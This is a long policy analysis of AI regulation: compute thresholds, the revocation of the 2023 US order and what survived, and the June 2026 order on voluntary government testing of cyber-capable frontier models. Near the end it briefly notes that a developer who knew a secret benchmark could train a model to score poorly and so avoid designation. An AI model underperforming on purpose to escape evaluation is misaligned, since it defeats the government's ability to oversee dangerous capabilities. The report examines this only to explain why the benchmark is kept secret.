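Compute for the largest training runs grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2018 and 2024, even faster than efficiency. At fourfold annual growth, a threshold meant to keep pace with the largest runs would have to rise from 10^26 to 6.4 × 10^27 after three years, while one meant to keep covering the same capability would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^24. By October 2026 the two thresholds would differ by a factor of more than 1,700, so an instruction to keep the threshold up to date means little until someone decides which purpose it serves. The 2023 order directed the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions as needed but did not specify that purpose.

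Erben and colleagues want thresholds to move with the frontier and pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a lower threshold would include many older ones. They expect society to adapt to older capabilities, for instance by using AI to defend against attacks, and they want other rules to address the remaining danger. This seems reasonable for hacking, where software companies can fix the flaws that a model finds. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where defences can take years to develop and a cheaper model may give more people the same ability.

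### Computation after training

A model can also improve after training without any change to its parameters. It can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers from which a program picks the best. Both use more inference-time compute, the computation spent on running a model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the compute thresholds of the 2023 order and the EU with the British approach and finds that none of them counts inference-time compute. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model works longer on each answer. He offers these figures as an illustration and does not report an experiment that achieved such a reduction.

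According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), many of the techniques behind such gains reach a plateau, where more computation stops helping until researchers find a better way to use it. Giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual inference compute might therefore waste most of it. But the essay also cites results on a reasoning test that kept improving as inference compute increased 10,000-fold. A developer below the threshold might therefore match one above it on some tasks, at a high price per answer.

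Adding inference to the threshold would be awkward. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 10,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B needs roughly 8 × 10^15 operations, less than a billionth of what it took to train. The total depends on how many questions customers ask, so a popular model could reach an enormous total through simple tasks such as writing birthday messages. The amount per question depends on the user's settings, and with open weights the developer may never learn it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference in any measure of a model's potential, which is sensible for researchers comparing models, but a legal duty has to be based on a number that the company can know when the duty begins.

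A newer, more capable model does not always use more training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had used less than GPT-4.5, a less capable model released earlier that year. A threshold would miss GPT-5 only if the model's training compute fell below it, and OpenAI did not publish a figure for either model.

Distillation is a more direct way to get a capable model from less training. The developer has a large "teacher" model produce answers and trains a smaller "student" model on them. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations and then a student with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The student's own training takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, below both the American and European thresholds, though the student may have picked up much of what the teacher can do.

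Whether the law counts any of the teacher model's compute depends on how it defines training compute. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes generating synthetic data (training text written by a model) in the total. Erben and colleagues would leave it out, partly because an auditor can rarely tell which model wrote a given text. Leaving it out makes the total easier to check, but it also lets developers easily stay below the threshold by using distillation.

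This gap was smaller than it looks under the 2023 order, because a company that trained both models would still have had to report the teacher, and its other duties did not depend on how it packaged the results. The gap is more serious when a second company distils the first company's model, or fine-tunes an open-weight model at a small fraction of the original cost. Heim and Koessler thought improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. Erben and colleagues are more cautious, and say compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept the same base models and made most of their progress through post-training that used little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, when total training compute was still growing.

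### How many models are above the threshold?

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as chips get cheaper and companies build larger clusters. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 operations and 81 with more than 10^26 by the end of 2028. The yearly increase also grows. In Epoch AI's data, two models had used more than 10^23 operations in 2020, and developers released over 40 of that size in 2023.

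Such forecasts are very uncertain. Erben and colleagues extrapolated the number of models above 10^25 to three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their confidence intervals ran from 25 to 2,007 models. Epoch AI had projected that the top models would pass 10^26 during 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. In September 2024, the Commerce Department still thought that virtually none had.

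If the rule only required paperwork, even 81 models would be manageable. Companies often train several models each, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had planned for quarterly reports from up to 15 companies. Testing all 81 models thoroughly for biological and cyber risks would take much more work, and a small government team would have to choose which ones to test. The right threshold therefore depends partly on whether officials plan only to collect reports or also to test the models.

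Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how many models had passed 10^26 by late 2026, because there are no reliable public estimates for that year's leading closed models. Epoch AI has looked for undisclosed large models by searching leaderboards for scores that match those of models known to exceed 10^25. This is useful for finding candidates, but it assumes that good performance indicates high compute, which is the point in dispute. A small model distilled from a better one could score as well as a large one. It is therefore hard to check the critics' strongest examples or the defenders' claims for the newest models. The reports that Biden ordered would at least have given the government the figures.

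### The European threshold

The EU set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American one, and attached heavier duties to it. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model above that figure is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. Its provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with almost four times the compute of the European threshold, but well below the American one.

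This fits poorly with Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude measure should carry light duties. But the Act lets a provider argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite the compute. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, the provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold and other factors that affect its capabilities. If it rejects the argument, the model counts as posing systemic risk from the moment it met the conditions, so a provider cannot gain time by objecting.

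The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, using criteria that include its data and its number of users. Erben and colleagues rely on this power in their reply to Hooker. A regulator that can designate a small but dangerous model does not need to lower the threshold for everyone. The 2023 order allowed Commerce to rewrite its technical conditions but set out no procedure for designating a single model.

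Lawyers still disagree about how much the presumption establishes. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, and that a model must also present systemic risk, which the Act defines separately. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects to the threshold on principle. The Act originally regulated AI systems by their use, whatever the technology behind them, and CERRE sees a single compute threshold as a departure from that approach.

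Others think the threshold is now too low. France and Germany pressed for a higher one to ease the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Erben and colleagues, who advised the Commission, recommended 10^26 because 10^25 would cover earlier models that probably pose no systemic risk. The Commission can make this change without a new law, but in April 2026 it still had not committed to it, even though tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Ansari still listed 10^25 as the rule in September 2026.

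### Capability, revenue and other triggers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes every threshold as a compromise between what a government cares about and what it can measure. Each alternative to compute involves a different compromise.

| Trigger | When it can apply | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Misses efficient and distilled models, and gains from inference |
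| Capability tests | Once there is a model to test | Depends on the choice of test and the skill of the testers |
| Developer's revenue | Once the company has sales | Misses rich start-ups with few customers |
| Spending on AI development | When the company sets a budget | Misses cheap models, and depends on what counts as AI spending |
| Number of users | After release | Comes too late to protect the weights or delay a release |

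Capability tests come closest to measuring what worries governments. Trump's June 2026 order relies on one, a classified benchmark for hacking. But a test of one skill can miss danger in another, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a model trained on particular kinds of data might be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general benchmarks. A developer can also adjust its results on a known benchmark more easily than it can cut training compute without weakening the model.

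Some definitions compare models with each other instead of setting a fixed score. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. This standard rises with the technology, so it doesn't need updating. But if progress stalled for a year, few new models would qualify, however dangerous the existing ones were. Hooker proposed a threshold that is automatically reset each year to a percentile of the models released, together with an index of several measures of risk. Developers would find it hard to plan, because their duties would depend partly on what their competitors released. The percentile would also shift if thousands of hobbyists published small models that year.

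*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models, because companies change more slowly. This would address the problems that distillation and inference pose for a compute threshold, since a covered company would have to account for its risky work however it divided that work among models. But revenue alone is a poor way to choose the companies. A large retailer could qualify without training anything dangerous, while a well-funded laboratory with no product yet would be exempt.

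A law can combine triggers to avoid some of these mistakes. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that pass both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Requiring both protects small companies, but it also exempts a small company that trains a very large model. Requiring only one would close that gap but cover more companies that pose little risk. Heim and Koessler prefer to use compute first to decide who must report, then tests to decide what happens next. The second step requires a government that can run good tests or check a company's own. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that until agencies have that expertise, compute and cost may be the only workable measures.

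## What ended when the 2023 order was revoked, and what survived?

Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, hours after he took office. Companies' duty to report ended that day, less than a year after the Commerce Department sent out its first survey under the order. But agencies had already turned many of Biden's other instructions into separate documents, such as memos, proposed rules and agreements with companies, and the revocation did not cancel these. Over the next six months, Trump's officials ended some, rewrote others and left a few alone.

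### The orders of 20 and 23 January

In Executive Order 14148, Trump justified the revocations by attacking diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism". He mentioned AI only in listing the title of the 2023 order. In Section 3, he told two of his policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind or change it where appropriate. He also gave the national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind.

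Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days after the revocation, dealt only with AI. It made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave three advisers 180 days to write an action plan: his science adviser, his national security adviser and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who held the new post of special adviser for AI and crypto. The White House published the plan in July 2025.

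The same three officials also had to immediately review what agencies had done under the 2023 order. If they found an action that conflicted or might conflict with the new policy, the agency responsible had to suspend, revise or rescind it as far as the law allowed. If that took time, as it does with a regulation, the agency had to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

O'Brien and Parvini (2025) pointed out in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* that Trump did not say which policies were holding AI back. He also set no deadline for the review and did not require anyone to publish the findings. In September 2025 the Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025), the White House's science office, was still asking the public which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" AI. The request covered all federal law, not just what remained of the 2023 order, but it suggests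 that officials did not have a complete list after eight months of review.

### The administration's reasons and the replies

In a fact sheet quoted in GovCIO Media's *Trump Signs AI EO to Reorient Federal Tech Approach* (2025), the White House justified the revocation mainly by accusing Biden of placing "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on AI companies that would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership in technology. In the January 2025 order, Trump added a second reason, that AI systems must be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". O'Brien and Parvini connect this to Elon Musk, then a Trump adviser, who had warned against "woke AI".

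The first reason poorly describes what companies had to do. The 2023 order's main direct requirement for AI developers was to submit reports, which Commerce had expected to take them little time. The reason is more plausible as a prediction, because officials could have used the reports to design heavier regulation later. The complaint about bias concerned other parts of the order, mainly those on discrimination.

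Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under Biden, called Trump's order "backward looking". She told O'Brien and Parvini that agencies would now spend their time reviewing programmes "that are already helping people, with an implicit intent to unwind them". She said Biden's policies had protected both innovation and the public. Trump had given his budget office 60 days to revise two memos on the government's own use of AI, and Nelson said the revised memos would show whose rights and safety the administration wanted to protect.

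Others thought it was too early to judge. Eric Gastfriend, who runs the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the January 2025 order "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. He also said agencies had frozen their work on Biden's AI policies as soon as Trump revoked the 2023 order. By then, little of that work remained. Most of the 2023 order had told agencies to carry out studies on subjects from cybersecurity to education, and O'Brien and Parvini describe this work as "largely done". They single out the companies' reports as one major piece that was still running.

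### The reports and the unfinished rules

In Executive Order 14148, Trump withdrew Biden's instruction to demand reports from AI developers, which ended their standing duty to report. He left in place the power behind that instruction, section 705 of the Defense Production Act, and included the usual clause preserving "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". Commerce could still legally have sent AI companies another survey the following week.

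The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the proposed rule on quarterly reports, lost its purpose when the order it rested on was revoked. It is less clear whether the bureau formally withdrew the proposal. The government's *Regulatory Reform Report* on fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, counts 646 deregulatory actions across all agencies. The AI rule is not among the nine entries for Commerce, which cover matters such as firearms licences and environmental procedures. The bureau may still have dropped the proposal, since an agency can do so without counting it as a completed action.

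Removing a rule that an agency has already issued takes more work than revoking an executive order. The AI Diffusion Rule, an export control from Biden's last week in office, did not depend on the 2023 order, so the Bureau of Industry and Security had to announce separately, in May 2025, that it was rescinding the rule.

The proposed rule on foreign customers of American cloud companies lost the part of its basis that concerned AI training when the 2023 order was revoked. But the national emergency behind the rule continued, as Trump told Congress in a letter of 17 March 2025, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A later administration that wanted cloud companies to report AI training by foreign customers would need a new order and a final rule, but not a new statute or emergency.

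### What agencies must do with their own AI

In 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued two memos on how agencies should use and buy AI. The first, M-24-10, told agencies to show that their AI tools were not harming the public or stop using them. Shalanda Young, Biden's budget director, cited two statutes as well as the 2023 order as authority for the memo (Young, in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*). The memo therefore had a legal basis apart from the order, and it stayed in place after the revocation until OMB replaced it.

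OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), on 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline. Its tone is very different from the Biden memo's. OMB tells agencies to be "forward-leaning and pro-innovation", to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and to buy American AI. In a White House (2025) press release, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI on bureaucracy and outdated purchasing.

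Most of Biden's safeguards are still there. M-24-10 had applied special precautions to two kinds of AI, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". M-25-21 merges them into one category, "high-impact" AI, which covers systems whose output serves as a basis for important decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services. An agency that wants to use such a system has to take these steps:

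1. It tests the system before use and writes an assessment of the likely effects.
2. Someone independent reviews the case before an official accepts the risk.
3. The agency monitors the system in use and makes sure that people can step in.
4. If the system performs badly, the agency stops using it until it has fixed the problem. If it cannot reduce the risk properly, it has to give the system up.

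An agency can waive some of these requirements when it has good reason, as it could under Biden, but it has to disclose the waiver publicly.

M-25-21 also keeps the chief AI officers Biden told agencies to appoint. At least 57 agencies had one by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), and OMB gave the rest 60 days to appoint one. Agencies must still publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires them to list every high-impact use individually, and cites both the 2022 statute on inventories and Trump's first-term order.

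Brookings concludes that the continuity between the old and new memos is "more striking than the change". That is a fair reading of the text, and by Nelson's own test the administration kept more of Biden's protections than she had expected. But OMB made some changes that matter. It dropped two items from the list of sensitive uses, AI in election infrastructure and AI that imitates a person's likeness without consent. It also extended Biden's deadline for agencies to bring their systems into line or switch them off, from 1 December 2024 to April 2026. A system that was already overdue when Trump took office could run for more than another year.

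Agencies also have more freedom to decide how they comply. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, calls the new approach "more flexible" and "agency-driven". M-25-21 lets agency heads delegate decisions about which risks to accept. The law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* lists agency leaders' greater power among the main differences.

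How much this freedom matters depends on how well agencies followed the old rules, and their record is poor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies in December 2023 to get them to meet existing AI requirements. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of the recommendations and the other 16 had carried out none, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Some of the requirements dated from Trump's first term, so the failures spanned several years and administrations of both parties.

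In April 2025, M-25-22 likewise replaced Biden's second memo, M-24-18, on buying AI. It applies to tenders issued after 1 October 2025 and keeps most of the earlier principles, such as competition between suppliers and attention to risk. It is stricter than Biden's memo in barring suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data unless the agency explicitly agrees. Brookings cautions that OMB's memos bind only agencies, so suppliers have to follow such rules only once agencies write them into contracts or purchasing regulations.

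### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Biden's Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it evaluate their models. These agreements were voluntary, so they did not end when the reporting duty did.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". But Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* found that CAISI's main work had stayed largely the same. CAISI still tests frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also made it the companies' main government contact for testing, a role Biden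 had given the institute in a national security memorandum.

No statute establishes the centre, so a commerce secretary could rename it again or close it without asking Congress. Lawmakers have drafted bills to establish it by statute, but Congress had passed none when Tom's Hardware reported on the centre in May 2026. The centre's leadership has also been open to political pressure. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job after four days in 2026. The Washington Post reported that White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute.

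### The security memorandum and the data centre order

Biden's national security memorandum on AI, from October 2024, covered the military and the intelligence agencies. Trump did not include it in his list of revocations on 20 January. It fell instead under a review of all Biden's national security memoranda. The White House apparently never published the national security adviser's recommendations, so the memorandum's status at the end of 2025 is uncertain. M-25-21, which sets public rules for uses of AI such as handling benefit claims, does not apply to AI used as part of national security systems. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure which of Biden's rules still apply to an AI system that selects targets.

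Trump had no obvious reason to quickly revoke Executive Order 14141, Biden's order on data centres. It was meant to open federal land to them, and the day after his inauguration Trump said, "I'd like to see federal lands opened up for data centers," as GovCIO Media reported. The White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, a second round of revocations in March 2025, also left the order in place. When Trump replaced it with Executive Order 14318 on 23 July, he kept the aim of building on federal land but dropped Biden's requirement that developers bring enough new clean power.

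### What was left at the end of 2025

| Outcome | Part of Biden's policy | What changed it | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended | Reports on large models and computing clusters | Executive Order 14148, 20 January 2025 | No standing duty, but section 705 of the DPA still lets the government demand information |
| Ended | Data centre order (14141) | Executive Order 14318, 23 July 2025 | Trump's own data centre order in force |
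| Unfinished | Proposed rule on quarterly reports | Executive Order 14148 removed its basis | Never final, and formal withdrawal unconfirmed |
| Unfinished | Proposed rule on foreign cloud customers | Executive Order 14148 removed the part of its basis that concerned AI | Never final, with the cyber emergency still in effect |
| Renamed | US AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department, June 2025 | CAISI, with much the same work and no statute behind it |
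| Rewritten | Memo on agencies' use of AI (M-24-10) | M-25-21, 3 April 2025 | Most safeguards kept, with compliance due in April 2026 |
| Rewritten | Memo on buying AI (M-24-18) | M-25-22, April 2025 | Applies to tenders issued after 1 October 2025 |
| Kept | Chief AI officers and yearly inventories | M-25-21 confirmed both | In force, with inventories also required by statute |
| Kept | Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Nothing in 2025 | In force, and renegotiated by May 2026 |
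| Unclear | National security memorandum of October 2024 | Review ordered on 20 January 2025 | No published decision |

For federal agencies, the reversal was small. GAO still counted 94 AI requirements in July 2025, from five statutes, six executive orders and three OMB memos. Biden's order alone had contained over 100, but the two figures are not comparable because GAO counted only requirements with government-wide effects and work still to do.

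The change was larger for AI companies, although it affected few firms and only one duty, which was to report to the government. The reporting requirement was the only part of the 2023 order that gave the government a right to learn about frontier models before release. After January 2025, the government depended on what companies chose to share.

### What companies went on submitting for tests

At least some companies continued to submit models for testing. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that developers had not yet released. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that its testers could find capabilities that the safeguards would normally block. CAISI did not say how many of these evaluations took place after the revocation, so the total is good evidence that testing survived but not of whether companies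 submitted more or fewer models than before.

In the same month, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs. The original OpenAI and Anthropic agreements already provided for joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The new agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Companies have their own reasons to take part. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* that testing builds trust in advanced AI and helps the company stay ahead of misuse such as AI-driven cyberattacks.

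These agreements go further than Biden's order in one respect, because CAISI's staff can examine a model themselves instead of relying on the company's own results. But testing a model does not reveal a company's planned training runs or the location of its computing clusters. Biden's order required companies to report both, along with the security of their model weights. The published descriptions of the CAISI agreements do not mention any of these subjects.

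Coverage was also thinner after the revocation. More than 15 months passed between the end of the reporting duty and the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These companies may have told the government a good deal in private in that time, but the 2023 order no longer required them to. Meta, one of the main American developers of open-weight models, was not among the five companies with agreements in May 2026. Outsiders also cannot compare what companies disclosed before and after the revocation, because the earlier reports were confidential under the DPA.

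## Why did the June 2026 order bring back government testing before release, and how does it work?

Trump returned to office promising to keep the government out of the AI industry's way, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. His officials changed course after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find and exploit serious software flaws on its own.

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something its programmers never intended, such as reading other people's passwords or taking control of the machine, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Finding vulnerabilities by hand takes skill and time, and a flaw in an old, widely used program can go unnoticed for years. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the worry that frontier models would find such long-overlooked flaws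 in crucial systems and that people would use those flaws to do harm.

A model that can find security flaws can help a bank's engineers repair them or help a criminal break in. Much depends on who gets the model first, so in April Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners, who could strengthen their defences before the technology became more widely available. The June order follows the same plan but gives the government access before the partners.

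Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber prompted the order, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, helped lead the White House's response to Mythos and later carried out the order. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had consulted banks while developing the order, Traders Union reported.

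### The signing Trump cancelled

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May. He called off the ceremony hours before it was due to start, according to The Washington Times (2026). Technology executives had already gathered at the White House, according to *New AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Jenner & Block. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," Trump told reporters. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) says that several prominent executives had reportedly objected to the text.

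The May draft asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days. One industry complaint was that this would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and some industry officials wanted 14 days. The signed order shortened the period to 30 days. The lobbying firm BGR found only one other notable change, which added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)).

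"Scaled-back" therefore fairly describes the number of days but not the design. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls the signed text "nearly identical" to a draft Politico published on 22 May. The clause ruling out mandatory licensing was probably in the May draft too, since BGR does not list it among the changes.

Officials kept discussing the order's legal authority after the ceremony was cancelled. A government list of withheld documents includes a seven-page draft order from 24 May, with a discussion of legal authority between Cairncross's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Trump signed the order quietly on 2 June.

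### From the classified benchmark to the trusted partners

The order gives the main jobs to the Treasury and two security agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian ones. Section 3, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

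1. **Benchmark.** The agencies develop a classified way to measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. **Enquiry.** A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that standard.
3. **Designation.** The director of the NSA decides, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.
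4. **Government access.** The developer lets the government use a covered model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect the company's secrets and intellectual property.
5. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose which organisations get the model next, so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals.

The government's 30 days with a model end when the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". Many summaries wrongly say they end at public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model before the public does. If a developer gave the government access on 1 September, the partners could get the model on 1 October, and the public might wait several weeks more.

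The order also does not specify which agency examines the model during the 30 days or what happens if the results are alarming. It gives the government no power to stop a release. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have required permits without a statute that allowed it, and he named none, citing only the Constitution and "the laws of the United States".

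Companies that take part may also face "more probing questions" about a model's design, training data and test results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government will then hold sensitive details about several companies' models, which the service warns could make government systems a target for hackers.

In the order, Trump also gave agencies 30 days to prioritise protecting military and civilian networks. He told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". He told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

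### A clearinghouse for software flaws

When many organisations use AI to search the same software for flaws, they can report the same flaw many times and overwhelm the people who have to fix it. Releasing a patch (a corrective update) at the wrong time is also dangerous, because attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not installed it. The order therefore required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate who scans which software, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches.

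The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July under the name GOLD EAGLE. CyberScoop reported that the Treasury runs it with help from CISA, the Defense Department, infrastructure operators and the makers of open-source software. The clearinghouse is separate from the model review scheme, so companies can join it without submitting models. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what obligations, if any, came with joining. The funding was also unclear, because the order relies on existing funds and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

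By November, patches for flaws that AI had found were causing outages at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies. Trump had set up the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse to coordinate such repairs, though the Wall Street Journal's account, reprinted by Hindustan Times, does not connect these patches to it. Democrats complained that the administration was slow to explain the outages.

### The framework of 31 July

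The agencies had until 1 August to write the framework for reviewing models. They produced the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. An official confirmed on 3 August that it was finished but did not describe it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House also would not say who had seen it.

White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. Participants, including employees of the chip maker Nvidia, discussed open-source models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies that were not invited learned nothing about the contents. Axios' sources said the White House did not plan to publish the framework.

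Officials started approving trusted partners before the framework existed. The government's list of withheld documents includes 28 records, nearly all emails, in which it told AI companies which partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model. The records date from 25 June, more than a month before the framework, to 17 September. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to Cairncross's office. Apparently, developers propose their own customers and officials decide which of them get early access.

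In early September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". Neither companies nor the government has to publish the results, or even say whether a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman's remark is therefore some of the best public evidence that a company has used the framework, though he did not say what the testers found.

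The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British government's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. An unnamed official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relied on a Politico report. The published order does not mention foreign testers. Anthropic seems to have complied, since it did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1. The institute did test Astra before its release.

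Cairncross lost his job in November. A person familiar with the change told the Wall Street Journal that he lacked the credentials for the job. His successor, Kirsten Davies, had been the Defense Department's chief information officer.

### The 2023 and 2026 regimes compared

| | The 2023 order | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | A classified cyber benchmark, with the NSA director deciding |
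| Duty | Report training plans, security measures and test results | None, but developers may offer access for up to 30 days |
| Legal basis | Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | No statute named |
| Who tests | The company | The government, with no agency named for the 30 days |
| Dangers covered | Biological weapons, hacking, influence operations and models that copy themselves | Hacking |
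| When the government hears of a model | Before or during training | When the developer chooses to ask |
| What is public | The thresholds and the subjects of the reports, but not the companies' answers | The order, but not the benchmark, framework, partners or results |
| Penalty for refusing | Possible prosecution under the Act | None in the order |

Trump's order lets the government use the model itself instead of relying on the company's report. But unlike Biden's order, it doesn't give the government the right to learn of a training run months before the model exists.

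The trigger has also become harder to predict. A developer could calculate its training compute in advance, although compute is an imperfect guide to danger, but it can't calculate its model's score on a secret test and has to ask the government whether the model is covered. Outsiders have even less information. In July, American Banker pointed out that the government had not named any covered models, even though the order directed CISA to help small banks get access to them.

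On paper, Biden's rules for AI and cloud companies went further than Trump's, since only the 2023 order placed a duty on developers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* nevertheless describes Biden's rules as small next to what Trump's officials have built. That comparison makes sense only if it includes what the Trump administration has done with its other powers since June.

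### The fight to see the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against concentrating power in the presidency, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues on the group's behalf that officials now choose which companies can release products and which customers get them, with no outside oversight.

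On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. It said that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It also cited a 2015 cybersecurity statute, commercial confidentiality, and the privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, and noted that the two sides had reached an agreement in September. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds in the documents it reviewed.

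The government identified the draft order of 24 May as the only record that deals with its legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, and withheld that as well. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had already urged the White House in a letter to publish the framework. Tim Harper, who works on election security at the group, told CBS News that people are entitled to know how officials interpret the law in this area.

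Officials have good reason to keep the benchmark secret. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid designation, and a hostile government could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. A list of partners is sensitive too, because foreign spies could use it to find out which organisations have access to an unreleased model. The case for secrecy is weaker for the framework as a whole, which the White House has already discussed with a group of companies.

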